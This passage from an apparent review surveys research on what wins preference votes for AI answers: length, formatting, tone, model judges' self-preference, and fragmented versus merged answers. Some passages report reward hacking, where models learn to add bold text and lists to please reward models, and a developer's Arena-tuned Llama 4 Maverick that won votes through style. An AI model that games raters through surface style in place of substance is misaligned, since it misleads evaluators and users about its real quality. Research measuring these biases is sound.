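*D* is desirability, everything that makes an answer acceptable whatever its length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. The researchers estimate it with conditional entropy, which roughly measures how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the instruction. Longer answers usually have more information mass, but repeating a paragraph adds none. A model's win rate is the share of instructions on which its answer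 has a higher *Q* than the reference answer.

Hu and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions that evaluators use to compare models with a fixed reference model. GPT-4 wrote both the test answers and the reference answers, and judged them. In one experiment, the researchers varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. They pasted the same answer three times, or asked GPT-4 to be biased, contradictory, illogical or toxic, or to add broad and unrelated details. All of these versions won less than half the time against GPT-4's ordinary answers. Asking for relevant or logical answers raised the win rate above half.

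The other experiment used prompts for concise or detailed answers to vary information mass. The judge preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary ones to concise ones. Ten reward models ranked them in the same order.

To compare answers without an advantage for length, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five sets of reference answers: up to 200 words, 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. In this matched-length version, which they call AdapAlpaca, each test answer meets a reference from its own length band. They also collected human votes. These are the win rates:

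| What GPT-4 was asked for | Ordinary reference: people | Ordinary reference: judge | Matched reference: people | Matched reference: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concise answer | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| A detailed answer | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| A detailed, relevant and logical answer | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With ordinary references, the judge scored all three kinds of answer a few points higher than people did, including the concise ones. Matching the lengths brought the judge to within about a point of people. It also cut people's preference for the detailed answers by about half, from 11.6 points above an even split to 6.0. This means people were also responding to length or to something that comes with it.

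The concise answers gained the most from matching but still lost 70% of the time. One reason may be that the bands are wide, so a 40-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that writing to a set length may change the quality of a reference answer. Matching has another drawback, which they don't discuss. A 50-word answer that conveys as much as a rival's 400-word answer gets no credit for saving the reader's time, because its reference is short too.

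The equation is harder to test than the experiments suggest. Hu and colleagues assume that the two parts add together and don't estimate how much each counts. Desirability includes almost anything that affects quality apart from information, so it can account for most unexpected results. When the triple copy lost, for instance, they attributed the loss to poor consistency.

Their matched comparison gives a more favourable picture of preference training than Singhal and colleagues' study did. They compared each of three Tülu 2 models with a version trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses votes without a separate reward model. The training made answers 39% to 45% longer. It raised the win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 points against ordinary references and by 3.2 to 7.0 points against matched ones, so 68% to 84% of the gain remained. The two studies used different models and measures, but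 the newer result suggests that preference training can teach models a good deal besides length.

### Why longer answers win

The simplest explanation for why longer answers win is that they tend to contain more of what the reader wanted. In the Reddit and news experiments, the summaries that people scored highly for coverage also scored highly overall. Better models also tend to write more, which makes length look more influential than it is. In an analysis of about 98,000 Arena votes, Liu (2026) found that word count's weight in predicting the winner was 76% lower when the two models were evenly matched.

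Even experiments that pad answers may be measuring a preference for added content. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer mentions that regular exercise helps the heart and muscles and eases stress. The lengthened version is wordy, but it also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol, so a rater could reasonably prefer it.

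English-speaking annotators for PRIMEAPE favoured the longer answer on overall quality (60.9%) and relevance (58.6%), but not on truthfulness (50.1%) or safety (49.7%). If they also took length as a sign of effort or expertise, as raters might, we would expect them to favour longer answers on everything, including qualities that have little to do with length. The many ties on truthfulness and safety pull those figures towards 50%, so they can't rule out a small effect. Model judges rated the longer English answer more truthful 7.9 points more often than people did, so they may be using length as a general sign of quality.

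Saito and colleagues suggest that judges picked up the habit from human votes. Singhal and colleagues show how training could exaggerate it. In their three sets of preferences, the longer answer was preferred only 56% to 63% of the time. Yet when their reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, length and score correlated at 0.55 to 0.72. The models learned little from most of the pairs, and the longer answer had won in most of the pairs they learned with confidence. They also tended to favor the longer answer when they were confidently wrong.

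Training reward models not to favor longer answers is difficult. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation with length disappeared on WebGPT, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues had modest success by adding training pairs in which a padded answer loses, which reduced disagreement with people about length by 3.4 percentage points.

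In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) asked four models to judge answers to scientific questions. Gemma and Qwen clearly favoured longer answers, but Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four trained specifically as a reward model, did not. Adding an instruction meant to counter length bias changed at most 3% of each judge's verdicts, as we would expect if training had built in the bias.

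Long answers may also win because they are hard to check. Each extra claim can impress a reader who has no time to verify it, and Hosking and colleagues showed that crowd workers miss factual errors. If this were the main reason, experts who can look up the sources should care much less about length.

### Experts, repetition and simple questions

Raters who are indifferent to length are much easier to find than raters who choose shorter answers. The best evidence of indifference comes from *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare answers that cite the scientific literature. Length influenced their votes less than it influenced those of the general public. Its coefficient in a Bradley-Terry model was 0.141, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena, a similar site for answers based on web searches.

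Hou and colleagues then reanalysed 12,249 of these votes with a regression that also accounted for citations, for how much content each answer had that its rival lacked, and for which models wrote the answers. An increase of one standard deviation in the length difference lowered the longer answer's chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The same increase in unique content raised an answer's chance by 4.2 points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. These experts seem to have wanted more content, but longer answers had no advantage once the regression accounted for content.

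The same analysis of another dataset, ResearchQA, gave nearly the opposite result. Its 31 annotators had PhD-level training and also had access to the sources, but an increase of one standard deviation in the length difference raised the longer answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points. Hou and colleagues measured increases of only 5.9 to 11.2 points when Llama, Gemma and Qwen judged the same pairs. Experts can therefore favor longer answers even when they have the sources, and people sometimes favor them more than model judges do.

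The ResearchQA result is less secure, though, because it rests on 169 comparisons, all between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of these models usually wrote more and the annotators preferred it for some other reason, that preference could appear in the regression as an effect of length. This is less likely in the SciArena data, which cover 23 models.

Repetition is one kind of extra length that raters penalize. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the triple copies lost to ordinary answers. An early MT-Bench test padded answers by repeating the items in their lists. Saito and colleagues report that GPT-4 preferred the padded answers less than 10% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did so more than 90% of the time. GPT-4 still considerably favored longer answers in general, so a judge that detects repeated items may not penalize wordy sentences.

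Shorter answers can also win when they are better. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data by length, the resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 after standard training. The simulated annotators chose the shorter answers 57% of the time. This is perhaps the clearest case of judges preferring shorter answers, and it involved technical questions, where a reader often needs one working solution. On RLCD, however, the model trained on balanced data won only 44% of the time.

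There is little direct evidence that raters prefer shorter answers even to simple questions, where such a preference seems most likely. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a set of prompts that need only a brief answer, and measures how far chatbots exceed that length, but it doesn't test which answers raters choose. The paper cites earlier research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and complex explanations only for complex ones. In an example from Hu and colleagues, someone asked whether a tweet was offensive. People preferred the shorter answer, while GPT-4 preferred one of more than 500 words. But this is a single example, which the researchers chose to illustrate their argument.

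Instructions seem to affect how much length sways human raters. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked raters to judge how well each summary used the space it had, and length had no significant effect on their votes. *SocialArena* (2026) gave annotators detailed criteria for judging role-play and required a written reason for every choice. Winning answers were longer in only 51.05% of comparisons. It isn't clear that the criteria caused this, because the answers were short and the median difference in length was just three tokens, so length had little chance to affect the choices.

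A judge's preference for shorter or longer answers may also depend on whether it grades them one at a time or side by side. Saito and colleagues cite a study of news summaries in which GPT-4 gave shorter summaries better scores for faithfulness and coverage, mainly when it graded them one at a time and much less when it compared them side by side.

### Telling useful detail from padding

Many of these conflicts arise because the answers differ in both length and content. An evaluator can separate their effects by writing three versions of an answer. The short version covers the essential facts. The padded version states the same facts in, say, twice as many words. The detailed version is as long as the padded one but contains more facts. Raters then compare all three pairs.

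Suppose raters prefer the padded version to the short one 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and the detailed version to the padded one two-thirds of the time (odds of 2 to 1). In the Bradley-Terry model these odds multiply, so the detailed version should beat the short one at 3 to 1, or 75% of the time. Its total advantage in log-odds is ln 3, or 1.10. Length alone contributes ln 1.5, or 0.41, and the extra facts contribute ln 2, or 0.69, so about 37% of the advantage is length bias. If the detailed version's actual win rate against the short one is far from 75%, the two effects don't simply add up, and the evaluator shouldn't report a percentage for length bias.

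To produce padded answers, *ConCISE* (2025) prompted GPT-4o to lengthen answers with repetition and filler while keeping every fact and adding none. But the prompt also asked for "extra explanations", which a reader might find useful. Chen and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about whether padding was harmless, so people should check the padded versions before raters vote on them.

Extra facts can be padding too. Someone who asks whether a museum opens on Mondays doesn't need to know when it was built. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human votes, define verbosity relative to the prompt, so the same length can be succinct for one question and verbose for another. They also count an answer as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", so we can't tell from a high verbosity rating whether the reader benefited.

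Before the vote, the evaluator therefore needs to ask the person with the question, or someone with the same need, to list the facts they would use. Otherwise, the choice of a winner could influence the list. The evaluator can then write two detailed versions of the answer, one with the listed facts and one with facts that are true but not needed. A rater with good judgement should rank the version with the listed facts first, the short answer second and the version with unneeded facts last.

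Checking a single pair of real answers takes less work. If the longer one won, the evaluator deletes every sentence that repeats an earlier point or that the asker wouldn't use, then has new raters compare the pair. If the trimmed answer still wins, its useful content was enough to win. If it now loses, the padding probably won it the first vote, although a handful of votes could also change by chance.

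## Polish: formatting, fluency and tone

Polish is the grammar, fluency, formatting and tone of an answer. Raters can notice it, like length, without checking any claims. Padding wastes the reader's time, but good formatting may save it, so a rater who votes for the better-looking answer could be making a mistake or correctly reporting which answer was easier to use.

### Fluent answers with wrong facts

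In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) built a set of machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Some had factual errors, some had grammatical errors and some were too short. Crowd workers, expert annotators and language models compared the answers and rated those with factual errors higher than those that were too short or ungrammatical.

Raters can rank an ungrammatical answer below a false one even if they penalize factual errors more heavily when they notice them. Anyone can see that a sentence is ungrammatical, but a false date looks like a true one. Suppose raters who notice a factual error vote for the correct answer 80% of the time, but only 30% of raters notice and the rest split evenly. The correct answer then wins 59% of the votes (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50%). If everyone notices bad grammar and votes for the grammatical answer two-thirds of the time, the ungrammatical answer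 will rank below the false one. The order reverses only if more than about 56% of raters notice the factual error.

Wu and Aji blame the practice of merging every quality into one score. In their alternative, the Multi-Elo Rating System, raters judge qualities such as accuracy separately, and each quality gets its own rating. This improved model judges' evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to crowd workers' evaluations. We should expect roughly this result if crowd workers often fail to notice errors. A separate question about accuracy may lead a model judge to give more weight to a wrong date it had already detected, but it doesn't help a crowd worker who hasn't checked the date.

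### Bold text, lists, links and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) looked for formatting preferences in people, GPT-4 and reward models. The study first used existing votes to count how often each formatting feature appeared in winning and losing answers. The human votes came from about 50,000 Arena conversations, and GPT-4's came from about 170,000 comparisons on AlpacaEval.

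| Feature | People: winning answers | People: losing answers | GPT-4: winning answers | GPT-4: losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Emojis | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Links | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and that GPT-4 also favours emojis and links, while people don't. The counts are most convincing for bold text and lists. On emojis and links, human votes lean the same way as GPT-4's but less strongly, and the difference is about one answer in a thousand. We also can't treat GPT-4's larger gap on bold text as a measure of its preference, because the better models on AlpacaEval may also have used more bold text.

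The researchers therefore made controlled pairs. For each feature they took 200 answers that contained it, removed it, and had each judge choose between the two versions. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo and three of the six other models they tested, where 50% would mean no preference:

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | Skywork-Critic | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 99.3% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
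| Lists | 75.8% | 88.8% | 68.5% | 50.5% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 97.3% | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Links | 87.3% | 75.0% | 64.5% | 27.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 77.8% | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| Affirmative phrases | 88.8% | 85.0% | 59.5% | 28.5% |

All four models favor bold text, but their other format preferences mostly differ. FsfairX strongly penalizes emojis, and ArmoRM favors answers without links. Another model, Zephyr, chose the bold version only 37.5% of the time. Format bias therefore differs between judges in kind as well as degree, so a correction that suits one judge could make another worse.

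The judges' training probably explains many of these differences. ArmoRM scores several qualities of an answer before combining them, much as Wu and Aji recommend. It showed no preference for or against lists and almost none for emojis, but it still chose bold text almost every time. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness separately. Winning and losing answers differed less in formatting in that dataset than in the AlpacaEval votes.

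A small amount of biased data can teach a reward model to prefer formatted answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences from which they had deleted every answer with bold text or lists. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same amount of biased data about bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Language models trained to score well on such reward models then used more bold text and lists, since it is easier to change an answer's format than to improve its content.

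Zhang and colleagues also removed most of the preference by training a reward model with a separate component to absorb the effect of formatting. This cut the model's preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. Its accuracy on RewardBench hardly fell, but this doesn't show that the preference was useless, because the researchers had first excluded the test pairs in which only one answer used bold text or lists, where formatting could have helped to identify the better answer.

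### When formatting helps the reader

A cook can find their place more easily in numbered steps than in a paragraph, and a link lets a reader check a claim. Removing the numbering or the link makes the answer worse, so a judge that then scores it lower isn't necessarily biased. This argument is weaker when the judge can't open the link, and so can't check whether the page supports the claim or even exists. It fails for some examples that Zhang and colleagues give, in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content.

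People may have good reason to prefer formatted answers, and model judges may exaggerate that preference. Four of the five model judges in Soumik's experiment strongly preferred markdown, while the two human annotators barely did. A much larger set of human votes also points to a modest preference. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare anonymous chatbots. After controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting, it found that an increase of one standard deviation in the difference in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, compared with 9% for headers, 7% for lists and 4% for emojis.

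These estimates shrank when the researchers also accounted for length, readability and vocabulary. The figure for bold text fell to 11%, which would turn an even contest into a 52.6% win rate, and the estimate for lists was no longer significant. Varied vocabulary, at 17%, had a stronger association with winning than any kind of formatting. But lists, headers and length tend to occur together, so votes on real answers are weak evidence about each of them alone. That may be why lists look unimportant here, although people liked them in the controlled pairs made by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

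Voters might reward bold text because it makes an answer look careful or because it helps them find what they need. In conversations with several turns, bold text was much less strongly associated with winning, while vocabulary mattered about as much as before. This would make sense if bold text mainly influences people who skim. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ in other ways.

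Some evidence also suggests that formatting carries useful information. Adjusting the French ranking for all these features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but Zilinskas and colleagues could not show that the adjusted ranking matched independent measures of capability better than the raw one did. If formatting and length only distorted the votes, we would expect removing their influence to improve the match.

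A more direct test would measure comprehension rather than preference. An evaluator could give people either the formatted or the plain version of an answer, ask them questions about its content, and record their speed and mistakes. If readers of the formatted version do better, voting for it is sensible. The result would probably depend on the task, since headings help someone find a command in a technical guide but could spoil a letter of condolence.

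### Cheerful answers and requested insults

In 2025 Arena looked at whether an answer's tone affects votes. It had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort answers into five tones, from "very negative" (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic and encouraging). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, a 64% win rate corresponds to a 100-point gap, many times the gap between the top two models in late November 2026.

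Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that this reflects prompts such as "roast me", where the user wants to be insulted and a restrained answer is disappointing. An answer that insults someone on request is following an instruction, so its tone is part of its substance. But the classifier was instructed to ignore the user's prompt, so the win rates combine tone that suited the request with tone that was merely pleasant.

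Cheerful answers could also win for reasons other than their tone. A chatbot that refuses a request, or apologises for failing at it, is unlikely to sound enthusiastic, and people would vote against it anyway. Newer models also tended to be more expressive than older ones, and may have been better in other ways. Positive answers still had an advantage in Arena's regression, which estimates each model's strength alongside the effects of tone, emojis and formatting. The regression accounts for differences between models but not for refusals, and Arena warns that tone may correlate with quality in ways it didn't measure.

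The controlled pairs made by Zhang and colleagues give cleaner evidence about model judges. GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred answers with exclamation marks and affirmative phrases, but ArmoRM did not, so not all model judges favor an enthusiastic tone.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A developer who knows what voters like can train a model to produce it. In April 2025, Meta had a version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, on Arena (then called LMArena) under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". After users raised questions, LMArena said that Meta had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made that clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers themselves. It also added Meta's downloadable version to the site and changed its policies for developers.

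The experimental Maverick dropped in Arena's ranking once Arena controlled for formatting, emojis and tone, as did xAI's Grok-3, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. The experimental Maverick therefore seems to have won some of its votes through style. We can't tell from the drop how much of that style came from the customisation, or whether the experimental version's answers were less accurate than the public version's.

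Most developers train their models to suit users, which is fine in itself. The problem was that anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its rank got a different model from the one voters had rated. If Meta had released the customised version, its rank would have fairly reflected what voters preferred.

### Text that a model judge finds familiar

Model judges may also prefer text like their own, a preference people don't share. Researchers call it self-preference when a model rates its own answers above others that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that the better a model could identify its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text.

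However, a model that writes better answers should prefer them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of strong models' self-preference was justified. Harmful self-preference, where a judge chooses its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions that the judge had answered badly.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even these mistakes may have little to do with who wrote the answer. A judge that can't solve a problem may simply be guessing when it compares two solutions. To test this, they took questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model. They then calculated

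self-preference = P(judge votes for its own failed answer) − P(judge votes for another model's failed answer)

with the same question and the same better answer as the opponent each time. In reproductions of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance.

On AlpacaEval, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers an average of 37.6% of its vote, only 4.9 percentage points more than for other models' inferior answers. The smallest Qwen models showed no such excess, but it was 9.2 points for the 14B version, 11.9 for the 32B version and 22.9 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The correction therefore removes most of the apparent bias in weak judges but leaves much of it in some stronger ones.

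Another way to separate self-preference from quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No judge saw its own answers, but each saw those of a relative, such as a smaller model from the same family. The Qwen and Yi judges both favoured their relatives by 7.6 points. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Comparing how one judge scored different families was misleading, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. On that comparison, the Qwen judge seemed heavily biased, since it gave other families' answers only 46.0% on average, and the Yi judge seemed almost perfectly fair.

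The lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, and accounting for human votes on a subset of the pairs didn't reduce it. Familiarity may explain much of it. On average, judges assigned each token of a relative's answer about twice the probability they assigned a token from another family. Adding this predictability to the regression reduced the family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference. The judges also reversed their verdict in 55.4% of order swaps. Awuni and colleagues counted these reversals as ties, which probably hid some of the family preference.

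Newer models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. The study measured bias as the average rank an answer got from the other seven models minus the rank it got from the model that wrote it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol.

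Counting how often each model preferred its own answers would not have measured its bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked them highest, so its bias was 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%, which was still 0.32 places higher than the other judges ranked them. The models weren't just favouring their own names, either. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model wrote each answer on a subset of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

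Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't know which rankings were more accurate. Shared mistakes could also produce this result. A model that is wrong about a drug will include the error in its answer and later rate it as correct, regardless of style. This bias is just as harmful to a ranking, but rewriting every answer in the same style wouldn't remove it.

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Roytburg and colleagues show that the early estimates were much too high, particularly for weak judges on hard questions. Their method could also miss some bias if the replacement answer came from the judge's own model family, because that answer would be nearly as familiar to the judge as its own. The comparisons between judges suggest a smaller but persistent preference, large enough to matter when models are close in quality.

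*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that most model judges favour answers in English over answers in other languages. Familiarity with English doesn't fully explain this preference in one multilingual judge, M-Prometheus-14B. The correlation between its preferences and how unpredictable the text was to it was only moderate, at about −0.3 to −0.4 (negative because more predictable text did better). Even with the same gap in predictability, it was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when the alternative was also in English.

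### Experts with an hour to spare

If polish wins votes mainly because raters don't check, experts with plenty of time should be less affected. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare unlabeled slide decks, spreadsheets, reports and other work, some produced by language models and some by human professionals. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

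Experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human version in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest rate of any model tested. Claude excelled in document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 excelled in accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Even careful experts gave appearance enough weight that the more accurate model ranked below the one with better layout. GPT-5 led on plain-text tasks, which have little layout to judge, but those tasks also came from different occupations, which may partly explain its lead.

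Marking down poor formatting can be reasonable when the errors are serious. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting faults. A professional couldn't send these to a client, however good the figures were. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to inspect its files as images before submitting them. The black squares disappeared, the share of badly formatted PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also told GPT-5 to check its work for correctness and avoid verbosity, so the higher win rate may not be due to formatting alone.

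The experts may sometimes have guessed who made what, because the researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Expertise and time didn't produce a consensus either. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with them 66% of the time. It agreed with them less often on the work of strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference. Some of that drop occurred because the strongest models' work was harder to tell from a human's, and experts also agreed less with one another about it. But the gap between the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with one another was still larger for OpenAI's models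 than for the others.

Every loss also counts the same in the votes, whether it was caused by an ugly slide or a dangerous recommendation. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but not as good. They rated about 29% of it as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. The researchers could tell that GPT-5 was losing mostly over its formatting because the experts in GDPval had to justify their choices in writing.

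## One integrated answer against several joined pieces

An answer can read as though several people wrote it separately, even if every paragraph is accurate, well formatted and pleasant in tone. An integrated answer has connected parts, no repetition and one consistent voice, and an answer that lacks any of these is fragmented. Raters probably prefer integrated answers for most purposes, but the evidence is much weaker than for length or formatting. Most of the relevant experiments changed the content of the answers as well as how well integrated they were.

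### Where the pieces come from

Fragmented answers usually come from systems that divide up the writing, either to save time or to draw on more than one source. LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes a typical case. The company, which makes software for building AI agents, had several agents write sections of a research report at the same time. This was fast, but the reports were "disjoint" because the agents coordinated poorly. The developers then had one model write the whole report from the agents' notes. They kept the parallel agents for the research because a single agent covering several topics searched less deeply on each. This is the developers' own account, and it doesn't measure how much better the new reports read.

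Developers also collect answers from several models and have another model merge them, but the result can still show where the pieces were joined. *Thomson* (2026) describes a merging prompt that has to forbid any mention of the original answers, because phrases like "combining the best of both responses" otherwise turn up in the text. It also warns that the merging model will copy the originals' formatting. Chatbots that search the web have a similar problem. A reply might take one sentence from a news story, another from a manual and a third from a forum, each written for a different reader.

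Some experimental models write separate blocks of a text in parallel. In *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026), He, Feng and colleagues divided documents of 1,024 tokens into 64 blocks and used another language model to measure perplexity, or how hard each token was to predict. Perplexity was about 30 in the middle of a block. At the first token of a block, it was 379 when no block had any information about how the next one would begin, and 68.5 when each block could use the first token of the next. This small amount of coordination removed most of the difference, but perplexity at the joins was still more than twice that in the middle of a block. Perplexity doesn't measure readers' opinions, and a word that is hard to predict can still be a good choice.

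A rater who reads a fragmented answer may notice repetition, contradictions, missing transitions, shifts in voice or no overall conclusion. The best-documented examples of all these flaws come from an early attempt to make chatbots faster.

### Skeleton-of-Thought

In *Skeleton-of-Thought* (2023), Ning, Lin and colleagues asked a model for an outline of three to ten points, each three to five words long. They then sent a separate request for each point, all at the same time, asking for one or two sentences on that point alone. Each request contained the question and the outline, but none of the text being written for the other points. They joined the pieces in order and left the outline headings in. Eight of the twelve models tested produced answers more than twice as fast this way.

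These answers are fragmented because the model wrote each piece without seeing the text of the others. Differences between models can't explain this, since the same model wrote every piece. Asked how many times the Earth has orbited the Sun since life began, ChatGPT-3.5 put the beginning of life at 3.5 billion years ago in its third point, calculated with the Earth's age of 4.54 billion years in its fourth, and said in its fifth that giving a specific number was impossible. Claude, in the role of a famous chef, opened with fresh salmon and then said it would braise "the main ingredient", because the outline didn't name the fish. Its script for a video about jazz had no greeting or sign-off and went from festivals to instruments without a transition. OpenChat-13B, asked for a computer program, wrote out the whole program in several of its points.

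To find out whether the faster method lowered quality, Ning and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each skeleton answer with an ordinary answer from the same model. They used 80 questions in nine categories and showed every pair in both orders, counting opposite verdicts as a tie.

The result differed between two published judging prompts. Skeleton answers won 45.8% of comparisons with the LLMZoo prompt but 29.5% with the FastChat prompt. With either prompt, they were judged at least as good as ordinary answers about 60% of the time. The LLMZoo figures exclude mathematics and coding, where the method did badly, so part of the difference may come from the choice of questions.

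In LLMZoo, the judge also considers several qualities separately. On average, skeleton answers did better on relevance and on diversity, which the prompt defines as covering more perspectives. They did worse on coherence (how logically one point leads to the next) and immersion (how well an answer stays in an assigned role), though even on those two qualities they were no worse in about 60% of comparisons.

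The method worked best for questions that call for several independent points, such as how to manage time better. It did poorly on writing tasks such as emails, and on mathematics, coding and estimation, where each step depends on the result of the one before. Adding a step that sent unsuitable questions back to ordinary generation considerably improved quality on those questions.

The skeleton answers lost on coherence, but they differed from the ordinary answers in too many ways to show that fragmentation was the cause. For most models, they were on average one to two times as long. They were also numbered lists, and the outline pushed the model to cover more aspects of the question, which alone could explain the gain on a scale that rewards more perspectives. The losses have competing explanations too. GPT-4's main criticism of the emails and blog posts was that they were slightly less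 detailed, while the researchers noticed that the outline headings were still in the text. One email, for example, began with an instruction to introduce yourself and your company. The researchers thought that deleting the headings would greatly improve such answers.

Ning and colleagues did not use human raters because people would easily recognise the skeleton answers, which could bias their votes. That is a good reason if the aim is to compare content. But this section is about how raters react to answers that read as joined pieces, so that reaction is relevant here. GPT-4 could presumably recognise the pattern too.

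### Merging, selecting and pasting

More recent experiments compare selecting one of several complete answers to a question with merging them all. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (2025), Khairi, D'souza and colleagues took five answers from the same model, then either had a reward model select the best or had the language model Command A write a new answer that drew on all five. GPT-4o compared the results of both methods with answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11 languages.

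When Command A also wrote the five original answers, merging them gave a win rate 3.8 points higher on average than selecting one. Merging did better in nine languages and worse in Chinese and Arabic. The gains were larger when a much smaller model, Aya Expanse 8B, wrote the original answers, reaching 10.8 points in French. But in that case Command A was rewriting a weaker model's answers and may have added knowledge of its own.

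A merged answer can include useful facts from all five originals, so it may win more often for reasons unrelated to how well it reads. Translation is a better test of the writing, because the source text fixes the content and, roughly, the length. Khairi and colleagues had the model translate into ten languages, and merging beat selecting in all of them. In German, Russian and Chinese, the merged translations also scored higher than the best of the five originals. This suggests merging can improve the wording itself, but the scores came from an automatic measure of translation quality, not from votes.

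Merging answers may not always work better than selecting one. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) finds that selection can work equally well on reasoning problems, and cites earlier work in which merged answers were often copies of one of the originals, so the merging model was in effect selecting.

Merging also loses information, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. They gave 100 research questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, then had Grok 4.6 combine the three answers to each question in two ways. In direct fusion, Grok read the answers and wrote a final report. In the two-stage method, which the researchers call the Council, it first wrote structured notes on where the answers agreed, conflicted or complemented each other, then wrote the report from the notes alone. A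 model judge scored every report against a detailed rubric.

| Report | Average score | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 71.0 | 4,746 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 70.5 | 5,333 |
| Direct fusion | 69.1 | 4,101 |
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.2 | 2,277 |

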